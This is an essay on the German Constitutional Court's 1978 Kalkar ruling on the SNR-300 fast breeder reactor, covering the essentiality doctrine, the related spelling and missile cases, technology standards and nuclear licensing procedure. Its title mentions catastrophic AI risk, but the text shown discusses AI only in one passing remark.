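# Germany's Kalkar ruling: what parliament must decide about nuclear power, what risk remains, and what this implies for catastrophic AI risk

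## The reactor at Kalkar and the question put to the court

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued the Kalkar decision on 8 August 1978. It concerned a nuclear power station under construction at Kalkar, a small town on the lower Rhine near the Dutch border, and the statute under which the authorities were licensing it. A lower court thought the statute was unconstitutional because parliament had given the authorities too much discretion over a new and dangerous kind of reactor. The Constitutional Court disagreed. Lawyers call the judgment Kalkar I or cite it by its place in the official reports, BVerfGE 49, 89. They consult it on what parliament must decide for itself about a hazardous technology and how much risk the public has to accept once parliament has decided. *Constitution and Laws*, an overview of nuclear law by the German environment ministry (BMUV), still quotes it. The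 judgment binds only German state bodies and deals with nuclear power, so any implications for other hazards, including a catastrophe from advanced AI, are by analogy.

### A reactor that makes fuel

Ordinary nuclear power stations split uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. They use water to carry away the heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A fast breeder doesn't slow its neutrons. Some of them strike uranium-238, the common form, and turn it into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. The reactor breeds if it makes more plutonium than it uses. This appealed to a country that worried about importing its energy. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Kalkar lies, later argued that breeders could supply the economy with energy indefinitely, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978),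 the complete judgment in Chinese translation.

People fought over the breeder mainly because of its plutonium. Plutonium is highly radiotoxic, its isotope plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. Ordinary reactors make plutonium too, but as a by-product that can stay inside the spent fuel. A breeder runs on it, so somebody has to extract it chemically, make it into fuel rods and move those rods around the country. The other reason was the coolant. The designers used liquid sodium because water would slow the neutrons, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, which a power station needs to make steam. In the Kalkar design, one sodium loop passed its heat to a second, and only the second came near the steam generators. In a fast core, unlike in an ordinary reactor, fuel that melts and slumps together can also speed up the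 chain reaction and release a burst of energy. Engineers call this a Bethe-Tait accident, after the two physicists who first analysed one.

The Kalkar reactor was called SNR-300 for its planned output of about 300 megawatts. It grew out of a project that the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe had started in 1960, and Belgium and the Netherlands each took a 15 percent share in building it. Marth (1992), who led the Karlsruhe project from 1978, recounts its history in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. The electricity companies first wanted to build near Aachen, beside their lignite plants, but too many people lived there. In 1970 the Reactor Safety Commission, the government's expert advisers, recommended a site with fewer than 40,000 inhabitants within five kilometres, and Kalkar met that condition. Marth recalls that local officials elsewhere were then writing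 to the research ministry to ask for the reactor.

The licensing authority and its experts then had much of the plant redesigned. They wanted the reactor vessel and its cooling system to withstand a Bethe-Tait burst with mechanical loads of up to 370 megawatt-seconds, roughly the energy of 90 kilograms of TNT. They also wanted a "core catcher", a cooled basin under the vessel, to hold the molten fuel if the vessel failed. The outer building had to survive the crash of a fast military jet and the explosion of a gas tanker on the Rhine. Marth considers the core-melt requirements well above international practice at the time and blames them for much of the later trouble. The estimated price rose from 310 million marks in 1965 to 1,535 million in November 1972. That autumn the planners also tried to save on fuel by thinning out the uranium blanket around the core, which pushed the breeding ratio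 to just under one, meaning that the prototype breeder would have used slightly more plutonium than it made.

On 18 December 1972 North Rhine-Westphalia's minister for labour, health and social affairs and its economy minister jointly issued the first partial construction permit. Large nuclear plants received their licences in stages, and this permit approved the site and the basic layout, subject to conditions. Construction began in April 1973.

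### The farmer's suit and section 7

In February 1973 Josef Maas, a farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site, asked the administrative court in Düsseldorf to annul the permit. The court dismissed his claim on 30 October 1973, ruling that the permit infringed none of his rights. Maas appealed to the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia in Münster.

The permit rested on section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959. Its first paragraph requires a licence from anyone who builds, operates or otherwise holds a stationary installation for producing, processing or splitting nuclear fuel. The second lists six conditions. The operator must be reliable and its managers qualified; the rest of the staff must know the hazards and the safety measures; liability claims must be covered; the installation must be protected against sabotage and other interference; and no overriding public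 interest may stand against the site. The third condition, which mattered most, requires "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" (*Kalkar Case 1*, translated by Kommers, 1997). German lawyers shorten this to the "state of science and technology". The standard changes over time, because the authority must ask what precautions the latest knowledge calls for when it decides, not what engineers thought sufficient in 1959. The authority may also refuse a licence when the applicant meets all six conditions.

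Section 7 does not list types of reactor, so applicants must meet the same six conditions for a breeder as for an ordinary water-cooled reactor. The Münster judges came to think this was wrong.

The judges could not set the section aside themselves, because only the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an act of the federal parliament. Under Article 100(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, a court that is convinced a statute is unconstitutional, and whose decision depends on that statute, must suspend its case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court. The referring judges argue their view in a written order, the parties and the federal government may respond, and the Constitutional Court rules only on the statute. The original dispute then goes back to the referring judges.

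### The Münster referral

In an order dated 18 August 1977 (file number VII A 338/74), the Münster judges asked whether section 7 was compatible with the Basic Law so far as it allows the licensing of fast breeder nuclear power stations. According to the abstract in *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they thought it violated the separation of powers (Article 20(2)), parliamentary democracy (Article 20(1) and (2)) and the rule of law (Article 20(3)).

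All three objections faulted parliament for leaving the decision on breeder reactors to officials. The Münster judges accepted that parliament had decided in 1959 to use nuclear energy, but not that this settled whether to use breeders. They reasoned that parliament must take the essential decisions itself, and that its instructions must be more concrete the more a matter threatens basic rights, the more people it affects, and the more political conflict it causes. In their view, breeders ranked high on all three criteria, yet parliament had defined the authorities' powers so loosely that officials could introduce the whole technology by granting a licence.

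This rested on a prediction that the Federal Constitutional Court reports in some detail. A breeder's first load of fuel has to come from plutonium made in ordinary reactors. So the country must build up a stock of plutonium by reprocessing spent fuel, which means giving up the alternative of burying that fuel untouched. The breeder's own spent rods then need reprocessing too, with a great deal of dangerous transport. If a political or economic crisis made reprocessing impossible, the country would have to bury large amounts of plutonium and pass on the knowledge of where it was buried from generation to generation. Each step makes the next hard to avoid. The end state was called the "plutonium economy", and the Münster judges feared that guarding it would push the state towards a kind of surveillance that a free constitution does not allow.

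The judges argued that the Act's other sections, on the transport, storage and disposal of nuclear material, did not solve the problem. Taken together these sections seem to leave no gaps, but once breeders existed, they would only let officials react to a development that parliament no longer controlled. This is the best part of the order because it does not depend on any particular accident, only on who decides while there is still a choice. The remedy is weak because the order called for more concrete legislation without saying what parliament should have written.

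A month later, some 35,000 opponents of nuclear power demonstrated at Kalkar. Marth writes that the police confiscated axes, metal pipes and knives by the ton.

### The replies

The federal interior minister, answering for the government, argued that parliament had knowingly decided about breeders, since the official reasons for the 1959 bill mention them. Since then the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, had amended the Act four times without narrowing section 7, had repeatedly debated nuclear power, and had voted nearly three billion marks for breeder development. It could change the law at any time if it wanted to. The minister also argued that a statute could not spell out the safety engineering of a nuclear plant, because parliament lacked the expertise and the legislative process was too slow to keep up with the technology.

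The government also denied that the breeder posed a new plutonium problem. It said that Germany's ordinary reactors, running or under construction, would produce about 3,600 kilograms of fissile plutonium a year, while the entire fuel cycle of the Kalkar plant would contain 3,000 to 4,000 kilograms. It argued that terrorists could not in practice build a bomb from this plutonium and that protecting it did not require a police state. The figures show that Germany had a plutonium problem with or without Kalkar, but they are of little use in judging the risks of a country with a hundred breeders, which worried the Münster court.

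Maas's lawyers asked the Federal Constitutional Court to consider that larger picture, with 120 breeders by 2025 and 300,000 kilograms of fresh fuel transported every year, giving countless opportunities to divert some of it. Five kilograms would be enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb. They expected background checks on workers and on the workers' relatives and friends. A severe accident at Kalkar itself, they said, could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone. They also argued, on a legal point Münster had left aside, that the Act did not specify whether the necessary precautions depend on how likely an accident is or on how bad it would be. Officials were therefore in effect weighing electricity against human lives, which in the lawyers' view only parliament could do.

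The parties disagreed about whether Kalkar was the first step into the plutonium economy or an experiment that committed nobody to anything. The operating company, relying on an opinion by the law professor Fritz Ossenbühl, called it an experiment. The government and the Bundestag had declared more than once that they would not decide on commercial breeders until near the end of the century. Maas's side replied that a prototype settles the direction, since nobody builds one without meaning to build more. The company's own figures gave this some support, because they made the project look hard to abandon. The company had already put 1.2 billion marks into it and warned that stopping would cost Germany up to two billion more, while the German share of finishing it would cost 1.11 billion.

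The company and the state government were more persuasive on the law. The state government observed that the same words could hardly be precise enough for one type of reactor and too vague for another. More detailed wording would not remove the dangers either. The Münster court's real objection was that parliament had acted too hastily and had not thought through the consequences, which is a political criticism. The company added that the Münster court had challenged the wrong section, because section 7 governs stationary plants, while separate sections cover transport and waste.

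The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such disputes, also submitted its view, though it said it did not yet know enough about breeders to be sure. It suggested that section 7 could deal with the dangers as it stood, so they were no reason to strike it down. If the dangers proved real and nobody could control them, the applicant would not have taken the precautions that science and technology required, and the authority would have to refuse the licence.

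The Bundestag had a right to comment on the case or join the proceedings, which concerned whether it had done its job, but it did neither. Its legal affairs committee had recommended this course on 30 May 1978. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Übersicht 5 des Rechtsausschusses* (1978) lists the breeder case in a table of ten referrals, between a provision of military criminal law and one on war victims' pensions, and records that the committee discussed no alternatives.

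### The outcome

The Federal Constitutional Court limited its review to the first two paragraphs of section 7, the only ones on which Maas's case depended, and unanimously upheld them on every point. It held that parliament had itself decided to allow breeder reactors, since the Act counts plutonium-239 among the nuclear fuels and the official reasons for section 7 expressly mention reactors that produce it. The court found the conditions for a licence precise enough. It also held that the section did not breach the state's duty to protect life and health, even though it lets the authorities license a plant when they cannot rule out every possibility of future damage. The court found the authorities' discretion to refuse a licence constitutional too.

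The Kalkar judges left the reactor's 1972 permit untouched and found no fault that parliament had to repair, though they added that new developments might one day oblige it to look again. The farmer's appeal went back to Münster, where the court there now had to decide it under a valid statute. People sometimes misremember Kalkar as the case in which the judges stopped the reactor or sent it back to parliament for a proper decision.

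The mistake is easy to make because the SNR-300 never went into operation, though that was the result of a political conflict years later. The Bundestag also voted on the reactor on 14 December 1978, six days after the court published its headnotes, which can look like obedience to an order. In the English excerpt by Kommers, the court deduces from the principle of parliamentary democracy that parliament takes priority over the other branches of government. The court actually wrote that nobody may derive such a general priority from that principle, and it put this point first among its headnotes.

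## Which decisions parliament must take itself

Parliament must take the essential decisions itself under a rule that German lawyers call the essentiality doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitslehre*). The Federal Constitutional Court had developed the doctrine since 1972 in cases about prisons and schools, and the Münster judges applied it to a reactor. According to the Constitutional Court's summary of the pleadings, the federal government complained that Münster had stretched the doctrine too far, so the Constitutional Court had to decide its limits.

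### From prisons to classrooms

The doctrine grew out of the statutory reservation (*Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*), the older principle that the executive needs a statute before it may act in certain fields. Staupe's *Parlamentsvorbehalt und Delegationsbefugnis* (1986) traces this principle to the constitutions of the German states before 1848. In those monarchies the ruler's government ran the administration, and the elected assembly had a say only when the government wanted to interfere with people's freedom or property. The government decided everything else itself, including how to treat people such as prisoners, soldiers and schoolchildren. Lawyers regarded these people as already inside the state, in a "special relationship of authority", and ministries governed them by internal orders.

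The Basic Law does not state the principle explicitly. According to *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, some lawyers read it into Article 20(3) and others consider it customary constitutional law, but they all accept it. The democratic argument for it is that the people directly elect only parliament, so parliament must make the basic decisions about their common life itself.

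A German prison stopped a convict's letter because it insulted the governor, and the only legal basis for doing so was administrative rules. In March 1972 the Constitutional Court held that prisoners keep their basic rights and that the state needs a statute to restrict them. The ruling ended the doctrine of the "special relationship of authority", under which the state had restricted prisoners' rights without a statute.

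The courts turned next to schools, which education ministries in the early 1970s were reforming largely by ordinance, meaning rules a minister issues without a vote in parliament. Hesse reorganised the last years of grammar school this way in 1972. The state's constitutional court held the reform unlawful because the organisation of a school affects pupils' career chances too much to be decided by ordinance alone. The Federal Constitutional Court also treated the subject as essential, and in December 1977 it took the same view of sex education.

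A lesson in sex education doesn't take away anyone's liberty or property in the nineteenth-century sense. The court now looked at how much a measure mattered for people's basic rights, whether or not it took something from them. Staupe describes this as a move away from thinking in terms of interference, though it stopped short of a "total reservation", under which officials would need a statute for everything they did. Without this change, Kalkar would have been a much harder case to bring, because a nuclear licence gives a company permission and, at least on paper, takes nothing from the neighbours.

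### Whether a statute, and how much of one

Lawyers use the doctrine to decide whether a matter needs a statute and how much the statute itself must lay down before parliament may leave the rest to ministers and officials. Both requirements become stricter the more essential the matter is.

A 1981 ruling concerned failing pupils. A school act already existed, so the only question was how much the statute itself had to lay down. The court held that expulsion, particularly when it shuts a pupil out of a whole type of school, affects the pupil so seriously that parliament must set the conditions itself. An act that merely names the subject and leaves everything else to the minister is not enough. Making a pupil repeat a year is much milder, so the minister may write those rules. The judges added that this subject was so varied that parliament would be overwhelmed if it had to regulate it.

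Staupe distinguishes open delegation, where parliament authorises a minister to issue ordinances, from hidden delegation, where it passes a statute so vague that officials end up deciding. The Münster judges were complaining about hidden delegation. Article 80(1) of the Basic Law requires parliament to specify the content, purpose and extent of any power to issue ordinances. The Constitutional Court uses that article and the essentiality doctrine to help interpret each other.

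The court also holds that parliament must take essential decisions by statute and may not delegate them. Some scholars think that a plain resolution of the Bundestag, which would be quicker, could sometimes replace a statute.

### What makes a decision essential

Since Kalkar, the court has consistently held that parliament must take all essential decisions in basic normative areas, above all where people exercise their basic rights. The court decides case by case what counts as essential, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages have collected the criteria that judges and scholars have used.

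The first consideration is how strongly a rule affects basic rights. The court has so far applied the doctrine only where such rights were at stake, though it has left open the possibility of applying it more widely. Lawyers also ask how many people a rule addresses, how long its effects last, whether it costs a lot, and whether it changes the structure of the state or the life of the community. It also matters if a rule affects people directly and intentionally, or if parliament is filling in something the constitution left open.

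A detailed statute may, however, do harm where the facts change quickly, because officials can react sooner than parliament can amend it. Parliament may also leave more open where the answer depends on knowledge from outside the law, or where the subject is too complicated for members to settle conclusively. Some lawyers add that parliament has limited time and expertise. Staupe was right to question this argument, since a parliament can call experts and gets most of its bills from ministries anyway. These are all better reasons for passing a short statute than for passing none.

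The Constitutional Court does not regard the existence or intensity of a political dispute as decisive, although the Münster judges had used political conflict as one of their three criteria. Legal scholars are divided on this, and two former presidents of the court, Roman Herzog and Andreas Voßkuhle, took the opposite view in their academic writing. They have a point, because much of parliament's purpose is to debate contested questions in public. But a test based on controversy would make the powers of the state's organs depend on the mood of the day. The Bundestag passed the Atomic Energy Act unanimously in 1959, when, according to BMUV (2007), parliament and the West German public agreed on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Less than twenty years later, tens of thousands of people marched at Kalkar, but it would be odd if nuclear power had become essential only in between.

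### Nuclear power under the test

The Kalkar judges first considered what parliament must regulate by statute (the statutory reservation), and then how precise the statute must be. Luckow (1988), in *Nukleare Brennstoffkreisläufe im Spiegel des Atomrechts*, divides their reasoning into these two steps.

The judges first held that only the legislature may decide for or against the peaceful use of nuclear energy. In Kommers's translation, they cite the decision's far-reaching effects on citizens, especially on their freedom and equality, and on general living conditions. They also cite the kind and intensity of regulation that must come with it. A country with reactors needs licences, guards and controls on nuclear material for as long as the material is dangerous, so permitting the technology also means accepting rules that affect people's rights.

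Parliament may also decide against nuclear power. In a passage that Energie-Chronik reproduces, those who drafted the later law to phase out nuclear power cited Kalkar for the principle that this basic decision, for or against, belongs to the legislature.

The judges applied the same reasoning to the licensing of nuclear installations. Parliament has to set the conditions itself, and they found that it had done so in section 7 of the Act. The Act did not have to list reactor types. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the admission of nuclear installations as essential, but not the admission of individual reactor types.

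That summary slightly oversimplifies the ruling. The Kalkar judges also found that parliament's 1959 decision included breeders, a finding they would hardly have needed if they had thought the type of reactor never mattered. By the usual criteria, the decision to allow breeders seems essential, given how long their plutonium lasts, what they cost and what the Münster judges feared they would do to the state. The safer reading seems to be that parliament must decide about a hazard of this scale, that it may do so in general terms, and that it had done so here. On that reading, officials could not use section 7 to license something that the Act's words and history do not cover.

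The judges also rejected the idea that parliament should have stated in the Act that it accepted the risks of such a reactor, because the legislature already bears political responsibility for the consequences of its decision. This is reasonable, since a declaration would have protected nobody near Kalkar and given the licensing authority no guidance on how much risk to allow. But it would have made members vote on the danger itself, and a unanimous vote in a country with hardly any opposition to nuclear power is poor evidence that they had ever weighed it. The court considered implied acceptance sufficient, because by permitting the activity and setting its conditions, parliament makes itself answerable for the risk that remains when an operator has met them.

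### No monopoly for parliament

The Kalkar judges rejected the view that parliament must take every major decision because the people elect nobody else directly. They called this a "monistic" theory of power, which wrongly derives a parliamentary monopoly on decisions from the principle of democracy.

The judges argued from the Basic Law, which gives some very grave political decisions to institutions other than parliament. The chancellor sets the guidelines of government policy. In certain circumstances, the federal president may dissolve the Bundestag or declare a legislative emergency, in which bills can become law without the Bundestag's consent. If the Bundestag dislikes what a chancellor does, it can elect another one. The judges added that the government and the courts have democratic legitimacy even though voters do not choose their members, because the constitution that created parliament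 also created them and gave them their functions.

This is compatible with the essentiality doctrine because the doctrine applies only to legislation, which the Basic Law already assigns to parliament. Legislation includes making rules that significantly affect citizens' freedom and equality. The more deeply a legislative matter affects people's rights, the more of it parliament must settle itself. A decision that the Basic Law assigns to another constitutional organ does not pass to parliament just because it is important.

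### Spelling and missiles

In a case about spelling, the court showed that an issue's importance can count for little, even within the field of legislation. In the 1990s the education ministers of the German states agreed on a reform of German spelling and had schools teach it. Writers and newspapers protested, and parents in Schleswig-Holstein brought a constitutional complaint. The state's School Act had provisions on the general aims of education, but its parliament had passed nothing about spelling. The dispute was about whether these general provisions were enough.

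According to a Bundestag printed paper, the judges unanimously rejected the complaint on 14 July 1998. They held that the Basic Law does not stop the state from regulating spelling for school lessons and contains no general ban on changing it. They did not think parliament had to decide on the reform itself, because the reform did not seriously enough affect the parents' right to bring up their children or the pupils' rights to develop their personality and choose an occupation.

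By some of the other criteria, the spelling reform was weightier than the Kalkar reactor. It affected every schoolchild in the country and was meant to last. But a child loses very little by learning to write *dass* instead of *daß*. Apparently, the number of people affected can add weight to a serious effect on basic rights but cannot make up for the lack of one.

The possible effects in the missile case could hardly have been worse, but parliament still had no right to decide by statute. In December 1979 the NATO states had decided to station new American medium-range weapons in Europe. In November 1983 the federal government gave its final consent to the stationing of cruise missiles and nuclear-armed Pershing-2 missiles in Germany. The Greens, who had entered the Bundestag that year, sued on the Bundestag's behalf. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment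 of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), they argued that the 108 Pershings could reach as far as Moscow in 12 to 14 minutes. Such short warning times encouraged both sides to automate their decisions, which in the Greens' view made an accidental nuclear war more likely. They argued that the government should have obtained an act of parliament first.

The court rejected the application by seven votes to one. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires parliamentary consent to political treaties, but the government had only made a declaration within an existing alliance, and the majority refused to treat that like a treaty. Article 24(1) requires a statute for any transfer of sovereign powers to an international organisation. The government denied that there had been such a transfer, but the majority found that there had been one, to NATO. It held, however, that the 1955 statutes on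 joining NATO and on the presence of foreign forces already covered the transfer. Neither these statutes nor the treaties behind them mention Pershings. The majority thought that they could not have been much more specific, since strategy and weapons change too fast for a defence treaty to describe them in advance.

The judges then cited Kalkar against "parliamentary monism" and denied that the Basic Law reserves all "objectively essential" decisions to the legislature. In foreign affairs the government may take far-reaching and even existential decisions alone, because only it has the staff and organisation to react quickly. The constitution requires people to accept the political risks of this arrangement. The judges noted that the Bundestag had other means of influence, including the budget, and that it had debated the missiles and approved them by resolution on 22 November 1983.

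The Greens had also argued that the missiles endangered people's lives and that the existing law was therefore insufficient under the essentiality doctrine. The court declined to hear this argument because, in a dispute between organs of the state, a parliamentary group can defend only the Bundestag's own rights. The court therefore never applied the doctrine to the danger to life.

Justice Mahrenholz dissented. In his view, Article 59(2) was an application of the rule that parliament must take the essential decisions, and the majority had let the government avoid it by giving its consent unilaterally. He argued that the parliament of 1955 could not have authorised, indefinitely and in every political situation, weapons of a kind that nobody could then imagine. He wanted the court to examine whether the missiles raised the risk of war only negligibly, which he compared to the residual risk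 in Kalkar, or whether a higher risk was a serious possibility. If it was, parliament had to decide. He did not accept electing a new chancellor as a substitute, because it would not undo the consent under international law and was an absurdly large response to a single measure.

Mahrenholz also attacked the argument from speed, because strategy and weapons technology develop over the long term. The dates support him, since four years passed between the NATO decision and the government's final consent, ample time to pass an act of parliament. The majority's ruling still stands, however. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2024) returned to it after the American and German governments announced plans to station long-range weapons in Germany.

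### Who says what is essential

Parliament must settle "essential" matters itself, but the Bundestag's researchers concede that no clear criteria exist for what these are and what it may leave to the executive. An old joke among German lawyers is that "essential" is whatever the Constitutional Court considers essential. Parliament may therefore learn only years later whether a statute settled enough. The Kalkar reactor had been under construction for five years when the court confirmed that the statute was sufficient.

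According to the court, nobody can say in the abstract which decisions parliament must take itself. The answer depends on the subject and on how intensely the planned rules affect people, so a body of decisions builds up for each field. This approach has worked tolerably well for schools, where there are many similar cases, but it helps less with a new technology, for which there may be only one case.

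Staupe would replace the single word with a catalogue of criteria. This would at least force judges to say what they relied on, though not how much weight they gave each criterion. He also gives a better reason for the doctrine. A bill goes through several public readings, the opposition and the press can criticize it, and voters can see who took which position. A minister can issue and change an ordinance much more easily. On this view, the form of a decision should be proportionate to its content, and judges should ask whether a matter needs the slower, more public procedure.

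The argument that a decision belongs to the organ best suited to take it can favour either parliament or the government. In 1984 the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the separation of powers is meant to place decisions with the organs best equipped to take them correctly, and concluded that foreign policy belonged to the government. It expressly rejected the openness of parliamentary procedure as a reason to decide otherwise. Judges still choose which qualities matter in which field. Critics who fear that this gives judges too much power over politics may be partly reassured that the court left standing what the political branches had done in the breeder, spelling and missile cases.

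Another objection, specific to Kalkar, is that the Act predates the Karlsruhe breeder project by a year. It is hard to see how members of parliament could have decided about a reactor that German engineers had not yet started to design.

Defenders of the ruling rely on the Act's text and history, as the government and the court had done. Wagner (1989), in *Verfassungswidrige Plutoniumnutzung?*, cited the plutonium isotopes named in the Act and parliament's later amendments. Wagner wrote for the Karlsruhe research centre and was hardly neutral, but the point about the text is correct. It also makes Kalkar an easier case than the missiles, because the lawmakers of 1959 had breeder reactors before them on paper, while those of 1955 had no notion of a Pershing-2. The later amendments are weaker evidence, because a parliament that changes other parts of an act may not have thought about the part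 it leaves alone. None of this evidence suggests that anyone in 1959 had considered what an economy running on plutonium would be like.

The court sided with those who called Kalkar an experiment. It left the decision on whether to use breeder reactors on an industrial scale to a later vote in parliament, and said parliament might have to reconsider its original decision if later developments undermined it. This makes the later vote very important. But if Maas's lawyers were right that a prototype settles the direction, much of the choice would already have been made before parliament voted.

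## What may be left to the authorities, and what courts check

When parliament decided in favour of nuclear power, it wrote very little about how safe a reactor has to be. The safety condition in section 7 refers to the state of science and technology but specifies no wall thickness, radiation dose or tolerable frequency of accidents. Officials have to work these out for each plant, which the Münster judges had objected to.

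The Constitutional Court answered that a legislature may use undefined legal terms, which are deliberately left open for authorities and courts to interpret case by case. Section 7 has others, such as the "reliability" of the operator and the "necessary knowledge" of its staff. In Kommers's translation, the judges observed that officials and courts had always interpreted such terms, and that the precision a statute needs depends on its subject and on how intensely it regulates people. They acknowledged that when a legislature writes an open clause, it leaves the hard work to the authorities, and to the courts if somebody sues, and that these must make up for a "regulatory deficit".

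German lawyers distinguish an undefined legal term from discretion. Officials with discretion may choose between several lawful results, and a judge checks only whether they stayed within the limits. An undefined term in principle has one correct application in each case, so a judge can overrule officials who got it wrong. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees access to the courts to anyone whose rights a public authority violates. The open safety clause therefore seemed to give judges as much power as officials, and much of the later litigation was about whether judges should use it.

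The authority's power to refuse a licence even to a qualified applicant is true discretion, and lawyers have not settled how far it goes. A legal opinion for BMUV (2024), prompted by a fuel factory at Lingen, still had to examine whether section 7(2) grants this discretion and how an authority should use it.

### Three standards

Lawmakers usually use one of three formulas to tie a statute to engineering practice. The Kalkar judges ranked the formulas by how closely each follows new knowledge, and DVGW, the technical association of Germany's gas and water industry, credits the judges with this "three-step theory". Suppose, for example, that a laboratory reports that neutrons make the steel of reactor vessels brittle sooner than designers have assumed.

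If the statute required only the "generally recognised rules of technology", the authority could approve the vessel if most practising engineers still trusted the steel. Their opinion is easy to establish, and the machine safety law of the time used this standard. But a profession changes its habits slowly, so the authority would lag behind the technology.

Under the "state of technology", which Kommers translates as "state of the art", a better solution counts even if few engineers use it yet. The authority would ask whether somebody has developed a tougher steel or a better way of inspecting the old one. Germany's clean-air statute uses this standard. Officials can no longer just find out what most engineers think, and they and the courts have more trouble establishing the facts. They also still lag behind science because they cannot require what engineers are unable to build, so the laboratory's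 finding changes little if nobody can make a tougher steel.

Section 7 requires the "state of science and technology", so the authority must judge a reactor's safety by the latest scientific findings. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it, the authority must refuse the licence. The Federal Administrative Court had held this in 1972 in a case about the Würgassen reactor. The Kalkar judges adopted it, as Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, explained in a lecture in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981). The standard leaves out only what nobody has discovered, which may be a lot, since the judges described human knowledge as never more than the latest state of "unrefuted possible error".

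Benda also reported the legal scholar Lukes's complaint that the courts had in effect struck the word "technology" from the formula and equated "science" with everything humans know. Anyone could then demand unlimited safety, even if nobody could build it or pay for it. The Kalkar judges limited such demands with their threshold of practical reason, beyond which people have to accept the uncertainty.

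*Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for Switzerland's environment office (BAFU), sorts the technology clauses in Swiss and EU law into the same three types as the German ranking. The opinion counts a technique as the state of technology only if firms can use it on economically acceptable terms.

### Dynamic protection

Parliament could have specified the steel in the Act, but the Kalkar judges thought this would make people less safe. A figure in a statute stays until parliament changes it, and a company that meets it can rely on it even after scientists have found it too low. Under an open clause, the authority must apply the new finding in its next decision, without waiting for a bill to pass. The judges called this the dynamic protection of basic rights and described rigid rules as a "regression at the expense of safety".

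The judges agreed with the federal government that the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep reassessing a reactor's risk and adjusting the precautions, because many of the circumstances that affect the risk change over time. They added that if the constitution required exact wording, parliament might write unworkable rules or give up regulating the subject altogether.

This is a good reason to let parliament use an open clause, and the judges did no more than leave parliament the choice between open and precise terms. It is a weaker reason for keeping figures out of the law, because a fixed limit stops safety from improving only if lawmakers treat it as sufficient. As Benda noted, a radiation ordinance of the time set dose limits, under what lawyers called the "30-millirem concept", and also obliged operators to minimise radiation. A neighbour could hold the authority to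 the limit, while operators had to reduce exposure further as knowledge improved.

An open clause makes a plant safer only if officials follow the research and act on it. Courts judge a licence by the knowledge available on the day the authority granted it, so someone must order improvements to a plant that is already running. Benda thought the state's duty to protect life and health included updating outdated safety measures, but the authority must first notice that they are outdated.

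### From application to licence

An electricity company that wanted to build a reactor applied to a ministry of the state where the reactor would stand, because the German states administer most nuclear licensing on behalf of the federation. According to the federal environment ministry's *Handbuch über die Zusammenarbeit zwischen Bund und Ländern im Atomrecht* (2025), the state always deals with the applicant, but the federal ministry checks whether the state's decisions are lawful and sensible and may decide the substance itself. The same division of work applies today to research reactors and the dismantling of old plants, although the Act no longer allows new nuclear power stations.

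The company had to show how its design would prevent accidents and contain those it could not prevent. Few officials can check the calculations themselves, so the Act lets them hire experts, usually engineers from one of the technical inspection associations (TÜV). These engineers make the first independent assessment of the hazard. They check the design against the technical rules and write an opinion. The authority may then demand changes, as it did with Kalkar's core catcher.

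The technical rules come from several bodies. The federal ministry has published more than a hundred sets of nuclear requirements and guidelines, most of them agreed with the states. The Reactor Safety Commission advises the ministry on reactors, and a second commission advises it on radiation. The Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA), whose members include manufacturers and operators as well as authorities and inspectors, writes detailed technical standards. None of this is law in itself. The ministry's guidelines bind a company only once an authority has included them in a licence or an order.

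According to Benda, most German lawyers thought that a statute could not require everyone to follow whatever standard a committee publishes next, because this would hand legislative power to the committee and violate Article 80(1). A statute may adopt a particular published edition, but that edition soon goes out of date. Authorities and courts have therefore often used such rules as a kind of evidence. In a case about a power station at Voerde, the Federal Administrative Court treated the official air-pollution guidelines as an "anticipated expert opinion", as if experts had testified before the dispute arose.

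While the engineers work, the authority makes the application public, lets neighbours inspect the documents and raise objections, and holds a hearing. It also consults every public body whose responsibilities the plant affects. If a federal body disagrees with the authority, the authority must ask the federal environment ministry for instructions. Neither the inspectors' opinion nor a commission's recommendation is binding, so when scientists disagree, the authority's officials must decide for themselves which experts to believe.

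A neighbour can challenge the licence in court, but only to defend his own rights. He may argue that the precautions do not protect his life, health or land, but he cannot win by showing that the country already has enough electricity. Once a partial permit is final, he cannot challenge a later stage with facts he could have raised earlier.

### Mülheim-Kärlich and the value of procedure

On 20 December 1979, sixteen months after Kalkar, the Constitutional Court's other panel, the First Senate, decided a case about an ordinary water-cooled reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz. The company had changed its plans after the first permit. A local woman complained that the authority had let the company build without giving the neighbours another chance to object, and that the courts had refused to stop the work.

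The First Senate first considered what the state owes to people who live near a private company's reactor. The state licenses such a plant because the public wants electricity, and it thereby exposes neighbours to a danger that they can neither influence nor easily avoid. The judges concluded that the state bears its "own share of responsibility" for this danger, although a private company runs the plant, and that courts should examine the licensing rules as strictly as a direct interference with people's rights. This removes much of the difference between permitting a danger and interfering with rights, which had made Kalkar hard to fit into the older doctrine.

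The judges then held that the duty to protect life and health also applies to procedure. Parliament had created hearings and rights of objection partly to fulfil that duty. An authority that ignores one of these requirements may therefore violate a neighbour's basic rights, even if nobody can show that the reactor is unsafe. The judges added that not every procedural mistake has this effect, and they dismissed the complaint.

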